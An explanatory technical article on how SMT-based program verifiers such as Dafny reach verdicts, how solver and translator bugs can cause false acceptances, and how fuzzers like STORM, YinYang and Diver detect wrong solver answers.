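# Soundness bugs in SMT solvers and program verifiers found by fuzzing, and what they mean for AI-written code

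## How an SMT-based verifier decides that a program is correct

A program verifier tries to prove, before a program runs, that the program does what its specification requires. A proof covers every input, not only those someone thought to test. Many verifiers turn the code and its specification into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a separate program that decides whether some choice of values makes a formula over numbers, arrays, strings and the like true. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses Microsoft Research's Z3 solver this way. Amazon Web Services rewrote its authorization engine in Dafny, and that engine handles a billion calls per second, according to *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), a paper on proving mathematical theorems with Dafny.

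Verifiers and solvers are large programs with their own bugs, some of which can let an incorrect program pass as verified. Researchers look for these bugs by fuzzing, which means testing a program with many automatically generated inputs. Wrong outputs are hard to recognise when nobody has worked out the right ones beforehand.

AI has made this question more important. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both verification and fuzzing, finds language models strikingly good at writing the annotations and proofs that verification needs. Donaldson adds that in many settings nobody has to trust what the models write, because an independent checker examines it. This safeguard depends on the checker being correct.

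### One program, from contract to answer

Dafny is an auto-active verifier, which means that the programmer writes annotations next to the code and an SMT solver carries out the proof. The main annotations are preconditions and postconditions, which form a contract stating what a piece of code must do. The method below accepts any whole number x that is at least 0 and must return a result r greater than x.

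```
method Grow(x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires x >= 0
  ensures r > x
{
  r := x + 1;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which every caller must meet. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the method must meet in return.

Dafny first translates the method into Boogie, a simpler language that Microsoft researchers designed as a common layer under several verifiers. (Boogie is also the name of the tool that processes the language.) Leino and Wüstholz (2014), in *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment*, describe three products of this translation for each method: a check that the contract itself makes sense, a copy of the contract for callers to rely on, and a version of the body with a check that it satisfies the contract. Stripped to its essentials, the last of these looks like this for `Grow`:

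```
assume x >= 0;
r := x + 1;
assert r > x;
```

An `assume` discards every execution in which its condition is false. An `assert` makes an execution fail if its condition is false at that point. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) gave the first formal semantics for a significant part of Boogie. It defines a procedure as correct if none of its possible executions fails.

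Boogie then gets rid of the assignment. It introduces a fresh variable, say r1, and replaces `r := x + 1` with the assumption that r1 equals x + 1. Nothing changes over time any more, so what was a program is now a set of facts and a claim about them. From this Boogie computes the verification condition, the formula whose truth implies that the code meets its contract. Its general form is P ⟹ wp(s, Q), where P is the precondition, s the code and Q the postcondition. The term wp(s, Q) is the "weakest precondition", the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees Q once s has run. For an assignment it takes one substitution: put x + 1 in place of r in the postcondition r > x, and the result is x + 1 > x. The verification condition for `Grow` is therefore

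```
x ≥ 0  ⟹  x + 1 > x
```

and it has to hold for every integer x. A solver, however, searches for a single set of values that makes a formula true. So the verifier sends the negation of what it wants to prove, and in effect asks for a counterexample:

```
x ≥ 0  and  x + 1 ≤ x
```

Subtracting x from both sides of the second part leaves 1 ≤ 0, which is false whatever the value of x. Z3 returns unsat, meaning no values make the formula true. No permitted input breaks the postcondition, so Dafny reports the method as verified.

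That verdict applies to Dafny's `int`, which represents unbounded mathematical integers. With a 32-bit integer, x + 1 can overflow. For bounded types, Dafny also checks that each result stays within range. Judging by the list of such checks in the Dafny reference manual, a bounded version of `Grow` would fail this check at the largest possible x.

Now change one line, so that the body reads `r := 2 * x`, and leave the contract alone. The query becomes

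```
x ≥ 0  and  2x ≤ x
```

Subtracting x again gives x ≤ 0, which together with x ≥ 0 leaves only x = 0. Twice 0 is 0, which is not greater than 0. The right answer is sat, meaning that some values make the formula true, and the solver can supply x = 0 as evidence. Every other permitted input satisfies the contract, so a tester who tried 1, 7 and 1,000 would have seen nothing wrong.

Solvers return a third answer, unknown, when they cannot decide. Dafny's queries contain "for every" statements, so Z3 usually returns unknown where sat would be right, according to a footnote in the manual. It still offers candidate values, which may or may not be a real counterexample. This makes little difference to the verdict, since only unsat proves the method correct.

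If a defect in the solver made it answer unsat to the second query, Dafny would report success for a method that violates its contract, and no later step would catch the mistake. The error would also affect code outside `Grow`. Dafny checks each caller against the contract of the method it calls, not the body, so it would assume r > x after every call to `Grow`, even though this can be false. Suppose a caller passes x = 0 and then divides 100 by the result. Dafny must prove that the divisor is not zero. The solver correctly derives from r > x and x = 0 that r is at least 1, so Dafny accepts the caller, and the finished program divides by zero.

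One wrong answer can affect several checks. By default, Dafny sends all the assertions in a method's body to the solver in a single batch, so one unsat answer covers the postcondition, the array bounds and the divisors. An unsat answer is also harder to check than a sat answer. Anyone can substitute x = 0 into the formula and see that it works, but an unsat answer provides no values to test, unless the solver also produces a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check.

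### Loops, axioms and triggers

The example had no loop. Here is a slower way to compute x + 1:

```
r := 1;
var i := 0;
while i < x
  invariant 0 <= i <= x && r == i + 1
{
  r := r + 1;
  i := i + 1;
}
```

The number of passes depends on x, so a formula of fixed length cannot encode them all. The author therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Boogie first checks that the invariant holds on entry. It then gives arbitrary values to all the variables that the loop changes, assumes only the invariant and the loop condition, and checks that the invariant still holds after one pass. For the code after the loop, Boogie assumes that the invariant holds and the loop condition is false. Here, i ≤ x and i ≥ x give i = x, so r = x + 1, and the postcondition follows.

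With a weaker invariant such as r ≥ 1, which is also true, Dafny would reject the program even though it is correct. This failure to prove something true is called incompleteness. Boogie checks invariants before relying on them, so a false invariant would also be rejected. However, Parthasarathy and colleagues point out that the phases that remove loops and assignments both insert new `assume` statements, which can hide real errors in the program if the tool inserts them incorrectly.

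Our formulas also needed only arithmetic, which is built into Z3. Realistic programs use objects in memory, sequences, sets and programmer-defined functions. The translator describes these with background axioms, which are formulas that the solver takes as true without proof. A typical axiom is that the length of every sequence is at least 0. If two axioms contradicted each other, no values could satisfy both, so every query containing them would be unsat, including the one about 2x, even though the solver had made no mistake. The manual warns that contradictory assumptions in a user's own program have the same effect, and Dafny has an optional warning for proofs that depend on them.

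An axiom that begins "for every" has infinitely many instances, so the solver has to choose which to use. It chooses using instantiation patterns, or triggers. A trigger is the shape of a term, such as length(s), and whenever a term of that shape appears during the search, the solver adds the matching instance of the axiom. The matching takes known equalities into account. In an example from Microsoft's guide to Z3, the trigger is f(g(x)). Once the solver can treat f(a) and f(g(b)) as equal, f(a) matches with x standing for b, even though f(a) contains no g.

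If no term fits the trigger, the axiom goes unused and a true statement may stay unproved. Donaldson connects this guesswork with the instability of SMT-based verifiers, in which renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a previously successful proof fail. Engineers on Amazon's authorization engine reported that this instability grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments. A failed proof wastes time, but it doesn't lead the verifier to accept a false statement.

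### Which tools use which solver

Dafny sends its queries to Z3 through Boogie, and its distribution includes a copy of Z3. Boogie uses Z3 by default, and its project page describes support for two other solvers, cvc5 and Yices2, as experimental. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and F*, a functional language for writing proofs about programs, also send their queries to Z3.

The main exception is GNATprove, the verifier for SPARK, a version of the Ada language for software that must not fail. It translates programs into the language of Why3, a platform with roughly the same role as Boogie in Dafny. According to *Alternative Provers*, a page by its developer AdaCore, the commercial edition uses only cvc5 by default but also includes the solvers Z3, Alt-Ergo and Colibri, which users can switch on. Using more solvers allows more proofs to succeed, but it also increases the amount of software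 that must be correct, because a proof by any one solver is enough.

cvc5 comes from Stanford University and the University of Iowa and is the successor of CVC4, a name that still appears in older test results. Between them, Z3 and cvc5 stand behind all the verifiers named so far. A soundness bug in Z3 is thus a potential problem for Dafny, Verus and F* at the same time, though it does harm only if a verifier's queries use the faulty part of the solver.

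### The trusted base

The trusted base of a verified program is everything that must be correct for the verification to be reliable. For `Grow`, it has six layers.

- At the top is the specification. No solver can tell whether a contract expresses what its author wanted. Had the postcondition asked only for r ≥ x, the version with 2x would have passed, and rightly.

- The translator comes next, meaning both the step from Dafny to Boogie and the steps inside Boogie. According to *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017), the designers of the first step meant it to guarantee that whenever the Boogie version is correct, the Dafny original is too. If a bug lost the line `assert r > x` on the way, Z3 would get a query with nothing left to refute and would truthfully answer unsat. Boogie alone had over 30,000 lines of C# and more than 5,000 recorded changes when Parthasarathy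 and colleagues examined it in 2021.

- Background axioms need no bug in any algorithm to do harm, only a contradiction. AdaCore's *SPARK Architecture, Quality Assurance and Maturity* describes some precautions for GNATprove. Its developers realised the basic axiom sets in Coq, a proof assistant, to rule out inconsistencies. By default they also confine the axioms about a function to the places where the program calls that function, so that one wrong contract is less likely to poison unrelated proofs.

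- The solver is the largest single piece. Niemetz, Preiner and Barrett (2022), in *Murxla*, a talk on a fuzzer for solvers, put cvc5 at about 300,000 lines of code and Z3 at about 500,000.

- After verification the compiler drops the contract and turns the rest into C#, Java, Go or another language, whose own compiler then takes over. *Baking for Dafny* (2025), which describes a new compiler backend for the language, counts both steps as trusted. If either of them mistranslates `x + 1`, the proof is about a program that nobody runs.

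- Last comes the runtime, the libraries that the compiled program calls. The proof for `Grow` assumed unbounded integers. Processors do not have those, so a library has to imitate them correctly.

The layers fail independently. A false acceptance occurs when the verifier reports success for a program that violates its contract. A wrong unsat from the solver can cause one, but so can a dropped assertion or a contradictory axiom, even if the solver is correct. Compiler and runtime errors are different because the verifier's verdict on the source code was right.

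One could in principle prove the tools correct. In *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025) judged that verifying a modern verification tool from end to end had so far been infeasible, because it combines several complex components developed by different groups. In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, however, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) built a verification condition generator and a compiler for a subset of Dafny with method calls, `while` loops and arrays, and proved both correct. They used the compiler to produce working machine code for 18 example programs. They say they did this work because earlier research had found soundness bugs in both Dafny's standard verifier and its standard compiler.

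Developers of today's tools mostly manage the risk by tracking it. Each release of SPARK comes with a file of known problems. Soundness bugs have their own tags in this file, and each of their entries includes instructions for detecting whether a program might be affected.

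## Unsound, incomplete and other wrong answers

A fault in a verification tool may waste a few hours of a programmer's time, or it may cause the tool to report that a faulty program has been proved correct. The outcome depends on the kind of wrong answer and on the query the tool sent to the solver.

| Solver error | What happens | Effect on someone who relies on a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unsat | The solver answers unsat to a formula that some values make true | A program that violates its contract can pass |
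| Wrong sat | The solver answers sat to a formula that no values make true | False alarm: the verifier rejects a claim that holds |
| Invalid model | The solver rightly answers sat, but its values do not make the formula true | The complaint is justified, but the counterexample misleads |
| Unknown or timeout | The solver gives up or runs out of time | The proof fails, whether or not the program is correct |
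| Crash | The solver stops without an answer | No verdict |
| Instability | A harmless edit turns a quick unsat into an unknown or a timeout | A proof that worked yesterday fails today |

The faulty version of `Grow`, which returned 2x, illustrates several rows. Its query, x ≥ 0 and 2x ≤ x, is true only when x = 0, so unsat would be wrong. If the solver answered sat with x = 3, sat would be right, but the model would be invalid because 6 ≤ 3 is false. No value satisfies the query for the correct version, which returned x + 1, so sat would be wrong with any model.

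*Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024), a doctoral thesis that draws on five years of fuzzing Z3 and cvc5, uses similar categories and ranks them by severity. Wrong unsat is the most severe, followed by wrong sat, invalid models and crashes. The thesis classes unexpected unknowns and hangs separately, as performance bugs.

### Why the direction of the error matters

Fuzzing papers commonly count wrong sat and wrong unsat answers together as soundness bugs. This is reasonable for a solver developer, since both answers are false. A verifier, however, sends the solver the negation of the property to be proved, so it treats unsat as a proof and sat as a failure to prove the property.

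*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a small solver for program verifiers, illustrates the difference with a Verus function that iterates over a list of integers and keeps a running upper bound. The loop invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element seen so far. Verus sends the solver separate queries for the start of the loop, for one iteration and for the postcondition.

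For the query about a single pass, the solver searches for a counterexample, which is a state where the invariant holds before the pass and some element exceeds the bound after it. No such state exists, so the right answer is unsat. If the loop had already seen the element, the invariant covers it. If the element is new, the pass has just compared it with the bound and raised the bound if necessary.

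If the solver wrongly answers sat here, Verus rejects a correct loop. If the programmer had written the comparison backwards, so that small elements pull the bound down, the counterexample would exist and sat would be the right answer. A wrong unsat would then lead Verus to accept a broken loop. Correct answers to the other two queries would not reveal the error, because neither repeats this check.

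Only an unsat answer can produce a proof. Sat, unknown, a timeout and a crash all leave the program unverified, as long as the verifier treats a missing answer as a failure. Shah and colleagues scored solvers the same way in their tests on 21,531 queries from Verus, Dafny and F*, counting a query as solved only if the solver returned unsat. For a Dafny user, then, a wrong sat does about as much harm as an unknown. That harm can still be considerable, since the programmer may hunt for a nonexistent bug or weaken a correct contract.

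A wrong unsat leads to a false acceptance only if the program is also faulty. A query can be satisfiable even though the program is correct, as with the loop that computed x + 1 and had a true but weak invariant. Dafny should reject that loop until the programmer strengthens the invariant. If a wrong unsat let it through, the proof would be invalid, but the program would still meet its contract.

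Test generators such as KLEE use solvers differently from verifiers. A test generator collects the conditions along one path through a program and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies them all. Here sat is the useful answer, and the solver's values become the test. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless calls a wrong unsat the critical error for both kinds of tool. It can make a verifier certify faulty code or a test generator skip a path that leads to a fault.

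A false acceptance leads people to believe that the program meets its specification for every input, whereas a missing test leaves a gap in a method that isn't expected to cover everything. Wrong sat answers and invalid models do less harm in testing, because running the program on the proposed input shows whether it follows the intended path.

A second reason Mansur and colleagues give for singling out wrong unsat is that only a sat answer comes with values that one can check. Such checks can still miss errors. Winterer describes a wrong-sat bug in CVC4's string-handling code that the solver's model validator did not catch. A simplification rule applied to cases that it should have excluded. The bug had been in CVC4 since version 1.7, released in April 2019, and a developer fixed it after Winterer's team reported it.

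For some purposes, a wrong sat is the worse error. When someone uses a solver to check that a set of background axioms is consistent, a wrong sat hides a contradiction. In program synthesis, the solver's values may fill in missing parts of a program, and a wrong sat then yields a bad program unless a later step checks it. The total number of soundness bugs is therefore a poor guide to the risk of false acceptance, which also depends on whether each wrong answer was sat or unsat and on what the query was meant to establish.

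### When an unknown is a bug

Some of the theories that SMT solvers support are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly answer every question in them in finite time. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Donaldson notes that most interesting questions about programs with unbounded integers, dynamic memory or recursion are also undecidable, because an algorithm for them would settle whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A verifier for such programs that never accepts a faulty one must therefore fail to verify some correct ones.

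Often a solver gives up for a more practical reason. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, use an example with an unspecified function f:

```
for every x:  f(x + 1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

These three lines contradict each other. Applying the first line at x = 0, 1 and 2 gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0. With f(x) as the trigger, the solver finds this chain by starting from the term f(0), which produces the first instance. That instance introduces f(1), which produces the next instance.

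If we delete the last line, however, the formula becomes satisfiable and the chain can go on forever. Solvers therefore let users limit the depth of such chains, and answer unknown when the limit is too low. A limit of 3 is enough to refute the original formula. With a limit of 1, the solver would answer unknown, even though its code contained no mistake and the formula takes one line to refute by hand. But raising the limit can produce so many instances that the solver times out.

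The same limit explains some instability. Cebeci and colleagues showed that some solvers could assign different depths to the same term depending on the order of the search, so a harmless edit could push a necessary step past the limit. They did not consider these cases simple solver bugs, because they knew of no precise definition of what the depth should represent. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) found that instability also affects queries from other kinds of tools, including KLEE.

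An incompleteness bug is a failure on a formula that the solver should be able to handle, but it is hard to decide which formulas those are. Mansur and colleagues use a strict criterion, counting an "unknown" answer as a bug if the formula belongs to a decidable fragment, for which some algorithm always finds the answer. This criterion is clear but helps little with program verification, where queries are full of "for every" statements and generally fall outside such fragments.

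Winterer instead compares the solver with itself. If an older version solved a formula and the current one returns unknown, the formula exposes a regression. The thesis also compares related formulas. If A implies B, any values that make A true also make B true, so a solver that answers sat for A should also answer sat for B. Likewise, if B is unsatisfiable, A must be too, so a solver that answers unsat for B should also answer unsat for A. Returning unknown for the second formula in either case counts as an "implication incompleteness". This is weaker evidence of a defect than a regression, since one of two related formulas may be harder to solve for good reason, and Winterer presents such pairs as pointers to possible improvements.

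Regressions matter to people who build verification tools on solvers. Winterer quotes a developer of Alive2, which checks optimisations in the LLVM compiler, who complained that Z3 now returned unknown for many simple formulas it used to report as unsat. In another case, Z3 returned unknown for a short formula about integers that was plainly unsatisfiable. The fault was in model-based quantifier instantiation, which guesses values to refute "for every" statements. Even a million rounds of guessing produced no answer. Z3's main developer promptly fixed the bug. According to Shah and colleagues, verifiers typically switch this component off, so the bug probably had little effect on them.

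Winterer warns that when developers answer a complaint about an "unknown" result by pointing out that the logic is undecidable, a real bug may stay hidden, even though someone could fix it. The immediate effect on a verifier's user is the same whether the cause is a bug or undecidability, because the proof fails and the verifier certifies nothing false.

### Errors outside the solver

Suppose a program calls a verified `Grow` with 0 and gets 0 back, although the programmer wanted a larger number. The solver may have wrongly returned unsat, but several other faults would produce the same result.

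In one bug, the translator dropped the proof obligation for the postcondition, so the solver's unsat answer was correct but the postcondition went unchecked. An obligation stricter than the contract requires would instead cause a false alarm.

Contradictory background axioms also make unsat the correct answer, even when the query contains the check. Such a contradiction could be hard to spot. Shah and colleagues print a simplified version of the upper-bound query in fewer than 30 lines, but the original has about 6,000 because Verus adds a large set of axioms for vectors and other standard constructs.

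A proof certificate would separate a wrong unsat from these two faults. No correct certificate of unsatisfiability can exist for a formula that some values make true. With a missing obligation or contradictory axioms, the certificate would pass because the formula really is unsatisfiable. It confirms only that, and provides no evidence that the formula matches the program.

The compiler may also produce a wrong program from source code that the verifier was right about. Donaldson calls such bugs particularly insidious because code review and verification both examine the source, so neither will reveal them.

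Finally, the solver, the translator and the compiler may all have worked correctly. If the contract required only r ≥ x, the proof is correct but the specification is weak. A count of verifier bugs should exclude such cases, although they may matter just as much to the person running the program.

*Automatically Identifying Soundness and Completeness Errors in Program Analysis Tools*, a doctoral dissertation from ETH Zurich, points out that a tool's implementation can contain errors even when its theoretical design has a correctness proof.

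How much attention each layer deserves is disputed. *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers*, by Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues, records a debate at a 2025 seminar about whether fuzzing verifiers is worth the effort. Opponents suggested that serious problems might be more likely in specifications, libraries or compilers. Supporters replied that a single fault in a verifier can affect many programs. The record contains no figures that would settle the question.

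### A hard case: hardware equivalence checkers

Tests of hardware tools show that false acceptance and wasted effort, which the classification has so far treated separately, can be closely connected.

Chip designers often describe a circuit twice, once as a program in a language such as C++ and once as a register-transfer-level design, which specifies how data moves between the circuit's storage elements. An equivalence checker tries to prove that the two behave identically for every input. Companies rely on these checkers when they approve a design, so a wrong verdict of "equivalent" could let a faulty circuit through. A checker that wrongly refuses to call two designs equivalent wastes engineers' time, partly because they tend to assume the fault is in their own code.

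In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial equivalence checkers with their fuzzer, Equifuzz. It generates small programs in SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. Each program takes no input, so it has one fixed result, and Equifuzz pairs it with a trivial hardware design that outputs that result. If the program is valid, the checker should always report that the two are equivalent.

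The researchers found 16 bugs. By publication, the vendors had confirmed 12 of them (7 unsoundness bugs and 5 incompleteness bugs). Donaldson has since reported that the bugs have been fixed. Licence terms kept the researchers from saying which product had which bug.

The terminology varies between papers. Pardalos and colleagues use "incompleteness" to cover both a verdict of "not equivalent" on equivalent designs and an error message for a valid program. The wrong verdict resembles a wrong sat from a solver, not an unknown. They would not have counted a timeout as a bug, because equivalence checking is undecidable in general. They also use "false positive" for a wrong "equivalent", which is a false acceptance. In *Automatically Identifying Soundness and Completeness Errors in Program Analysis Tools*, false positives are instead the false alarms that an incomplete tool produces.

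Pardalos and colleagues found that they could often turn an incompleteness bug into an unsound result, and five of the seven confirmed unsoundness bugs had first appeared as incompleteness bugs. The 7 to 5 split therefore depends partly on which form of each bug they reported. In three of the seven, a checker accepted an invalid program, meaning one that the SystemC rules forbid or whose behaviour they leave undefined. Pardalos and colleagues count this as unsound because a program with undefined behaviour may do anything and so cannot be equivalent to a fixed design, though one could also call it a missing error message.

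Winterer observes that in SMT solvers, too, a single soundness bug often produces wrong sat on some formulas and wrong unsat on others. Suppose a faulty simplification replaces part of a formula with a stricter condition. The formula may then lose its only solution, and the solver returns unsat instead of sat. If the same part appears under a "not", the change makes the whole formula more permissive, and the solver can return sat instead of unsat.

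The defect behind a wrong `sat` may also make a verifier accept an incorrect program, so people who rely on verifiers cannot dismiss a report of one as a false alarm. An `unknown` from a solver that has reached its limit is less worrying, because it leaves open whether the formula is satisfiable.

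## How fuzzers detect a wrong answer from a solver

A fuzzer needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell that an output is wrong. A crash is easy to notice, but a wrong unsat looks exactly like a correct one, and fuzzers produce formulas too quickly for anyone to check the answers by hand. *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes a tool that generated about 41 formulas per second on a single thread and around 800 million over four months.

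Most published fuzzers detect wrong answers either by comparing the answers of several solvers or by constructing formulas whose right answer follows from the construction. The choice of method limits which bugs a fuzzer can find. For example, a fuzzer that generates only satisfiable formulas cannot catch a solver answering "sat" for an unsatisfiable one.

### Comparing solvers

In differential testing, a fuzzer gives two solvers the same formula and compares their answers. If one answers sat and the other answers unsat, at least one of them is wrong. This works for formulas of any shape because nobody has to know the right answer beforehand. An answer of unknown doesn't count as a disagreement, since it contradicts neither sat nor unsat.

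FuzzSMT, which Brummayer and Biere published in 2009, was the first fuzzer for SMT solvers. It generates formulas about arrays and bit-vectors (fixed-length binary numbers) from scratch, using a grammar, a set of rules for combining symbols into well-formed expressions. Mansur and colleagues point out that FuzzSMT by itself mainly finds crashes, and that it reveals a wrong answer only when another solver disagrees. A developer of the solver Yices2 told them that his or her team ran FuzzSMT continuously on new theories and used a separate tool, VoteSMT, to compare answers. STORM, the fuzzer Mansur and colleagues built, still found four wrong-unsat bugs in Yices2.

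The three researchers who developed semantic fusion also developed OpFuzz (2020), which swaps operators in existing formulas, known as seeds. The swaps are "type-aware", meaning that the new operator must fit the types of the values around it. For example, the query for the correct version of `Grow` is x ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≤ x. A type-aware swap could turn ≤ into >, but not into an operation on strings. Changing ≤ to > makes this unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. Because a swap can change the correct answer, OpFuzz can't use the seed's answer to check the new formula and has to compare the answers of different solvers.

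A disagreement between solvers doesn't show which one is wrong. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Skeleton Enumeration Empowered by Historical Bug-Triggering Inputs*, Sun, Yang and colleagues take the values (the model) given by the solver that answered sat and substitute them into the formula. If the formula comes out true, it is satisfiable, and the solver that answered unsat is wrong. If it comes out false, the model is invalid, but other values might still make the formula true, so the check doesn't prove that sat was the wrong answer.

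Sometimes two solvers disagree and neither is at fault. In *DIVER*, Kim, So and Oh used TypeFuzz, a successor to OpFuzz, to test dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic over real numbers. TypeFuzz reported two potential bugs, but on inspection both solvers had behaved as their developers intended.

Comparison also misses errors that the solvers share. Winterer and colleagues found an unsatisfiable formula about strings that Z3 and CVC4 both reported as sat, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. In CVC4, the cause was a corner case in the code that converts strings to integers, and the developers labelled the bug as major.

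Comparing different solvers also fails for features that only one solver supports, since no second solver can read the formula. Testers can instead compare the solver with itself, either under different settings, as Falcon does, or across old and new versions. Both methods miss errors common to all the settings or versions.

### Formulas that must be satisfiable

If a tester already has values that make a formula true, sat is the only right answer, so the tester doesn't need a second solver to compare against. STORM, the fuzzer by Mansur and colleagues, generates such formulas from almost any seed formula.

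STORM first breaks the seed into its component statements, picks a value for each variable and works out which statements are true. If the seed contains x > 0 and y < 5, and STORM picks x = 3 and y = 9, the first statement is true and the second is false. STORM then combines statements at random using "and" and "not", and keeps track of whether each result is true. Here "x > 0 and y < 5" is false, so "not (x > 0 and y < 5)" is true. Finally, STORM selects some of these statements for the test formula, putting "not" in front of the false ones. The formula is true for x = 3 and y = 9 however complicated it is, so a solver that answers unsat is wrong.

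The seed itself can be unsatisfiable, because STORM uses only its parts. STORM gets values for the variables from Z3, even when Z3 is under test. Any values will work, so an invalid model from Z3 would cause no harm, provided STORM correctly evaluates each statement under those values. Without quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"), evaluation only requires substituting the values and calculating. Mansur and colleagues use Z3 for this step too, and report that they found no bugs in that part of Z3.

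STORM can also test a solver's incremental mode, in which a client tool adds and removes assertions between queries so that the solver can reuse earlier work. Solvers often use separate algorithms for this mode, with their own bugs.

STORM changes how the seed's statements are combined but leaves the basic ones, such as y < 5, unchanged. Mansur and colleagues see this as an advantage because the formulas remain realistic. One Z3 developer who received a bug report assumed the formula came from a tool the developer had written for a PhD. However, STORM cannot introduce an operation that the seed lacks.

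To see how much STORM would miss, Mansur and colleagues collected the 21 wrong-unsat bugs that other people had reported in CVC4, Yices2 and Z3 over three months and that developers had since fixed. They removed any seeds that already triggered these bugs, then ran STORM on the faulty versions. STORM rediscovered 6 of the bugs. They suggest that longer runs might have found more.

Diver, the fuzzer by Kim and colleagues, can change the basic statements too. It starts with a satisfiable seed and a model that makes it true, replaces part of the formula with a random expression, and keeps the result only if the same model still makes it true. Take the seed x > 0 and y < 5, with the model x = 1 and y = 2. Replacing y with x + y gives x + y < 5, which is true because 3 < 5, so Diver keeps the new formula. Replacing y with y + 8 gives y + 8 < 5, which is false for y = 2, so Diver discards the formula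 even though y = −4 would make it true. The test is stricter than necessary, but it guarantees that every formula Diver keeps is satisfiable.

Most random replacements would fail, so Diver first calculates how much freedom each part of the formula has. In the example, any expression with a value below 5 can replace y, but in an equation such as x = 2 + y, each side must keep its exact value. Diver changes the parts with more freedom more often. In an experiment on 25 seeds, this produced 1.6 times as many usable formulas as choosing parts uniformly at random.

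Since Diver needs no second solver, its replacements can include functions that only one solver supports. Kim and colleagues found that 7 of their 25 bugs depended on such functions. They also ran five earlier fuzzers, including STORM and OpFuzz, on the seeds that had led Diver to the 25 bugs. They ran each fuzzer 30 times per seed, for an hour each time, and 18 of the bugs were missed by all five. These seeds favoured Diver, so the experiment shows that Diver can find bugs the others tend to miss, but not that it is the better fuzzer overall.

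When a solver answers sat, Diver also checks the values the solver returns, which exposes invalid models. Neither Diver nor STORM can find a wrong sat, because every formula they generate is satisfiable. Kim and colleagues accept this limit, saying that a wrong unsat is arguably the more critical error.

Diver handles only quantifier-free formulas about numbers and strings, which is a more serious limit for program verification. Dafny's queries contain many quantifiers ("for every" statements), so Diver leaves untested much of the solver code that Dafny depends on. STORM does accept seeds with quantifiers.

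### Joining two formulas

Winterer and colleagues designed semantic fusion to expose both wrong sat and wrong unsat answers. Their tool, YinYang, takes two formulas with the same known answer and ties their variables together to make a new formula with that answer.

Suppose the two formulas are x > 0 and y < 5, where x and y are whole numbers. Both are satisfiable, for example with x = 1 and y = 4. YinYang introduces a new variable z to stand for the sum of x and y. Rearranging z = x + y gives x = z − y and y = z − x. YinYang replaces some of the occurrences of x and y, chosen at random, with these expressions. If it replaces both, the joined formula is

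```
z − y > 0   and   z − x < 5
```

This formula must be satisfiable, because the old values still work when z is their sum, 5. Then z − y is 1, which is greater than 0, and z − x is 4, which is less than 5. The same argument works for any two satisfiable formulas that share no variables. Each expression has the same value as the variable it replaced, so the old solutions, together with the matching value of z, always solve the new formula, and a solver that answers unsat is wrong.

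The joined formula does not state that z = x + y. Leaving this out allows other solutions as well, which doesn't matter when the aim is for at least one to exist. With unsatisfiable formulas, however, that freedom would spoil the test. Take these two contradictions:

```
x > 0  and  x < 0
y < 5  and  y > 5
```

Replacing the second x and the second y, and joining the results with "or", gives

```
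(x > 0  and  z − y < 0)   or   (y < 5  and  z − x > 5)
```

The values x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 make the first half true, so this formula is satisfiable. YinYang therefore adds the condition z = x + y. This forces z − y to equal x and z − x to equal y, so both halves are contradictory again and a solver that answers sat is wrong. Winterer and colleagues join the halves with "or" rather than "and" so that the solver has to refute both instead of just one, which is likely to take more work.

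Besides addition, a fuzzer can use multiplication or string concatenation to tie variables together. Multiplication can turn linear arithmetic into nonlinear arithmetic, which is harder for solvers. With concatenation, z is x followed by y, and the replacement expressions extract x and y from z.

To test whether tying the variables together mattered, Winterer and colleagues joined the seeds behind 50 of their reported bugs with a plain "and" or "or". Only 5 of the bugs reappeared.

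YinYang gets the expected answer from how it constructs each formula, so it can expose errors that two solvers share, as it did with the string bug in Z3 and CVC4. However, the expected answer is only as reliable as the answers for the seeds. Winterer and colleagues used Z3 to sort about 75,000 benchmark formulas into satisfiable and unsatisfiable, then checked the result with CVC4, so the method still depends on agreement between the two solvers it tests. The risk of a wrong seed answer is probably small, since most of the seeds came from a standard benchmark collection that both solvers had already run on. Someone also has to work out by hand how to tie together variables of each type, which Winterer and colleagues list as a limitation.

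Two other fuzzers from the same period use related ideas. A tool by Bugariu and Müller builds string formulas step by step through changes that preserve the answer. Sparrow changes operators or constants in ways that have a known effect on the answer. For example, replacing x > 0 with x ≥ 0 in "x > 0 and y < 5" keeps every existing solution, so the formula remains satisfiable.

### Choosing which formulas to try

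Even a perfect oracle can detect wrong answers only on formulas the solver is given. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) ran seven fuzzers on Z3 and cvc5 for 24 hours each. In most cases, a fuzzer reached less than half of the solver's code, partly because the default settings turn off many components. Much of the later work on fuzzing has therefore focused on choosing formulas. The next three tools compare answers to detect errors and differ mainly in where their formulas come from.

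Winterer and Su (2024), in *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, generated test formulas systematically instead of at random. Their tool, ET, uses a separate grammar for each of eight theories, such as integers, arrays and strings. The basic grammars have only two variables and a few constants. ET lists the formulas that a grammar allows, starting with the smallest, and sends each one to the solvers. This relies on the "small scope hypothesis", the idea that most bugs show up on small inputs.

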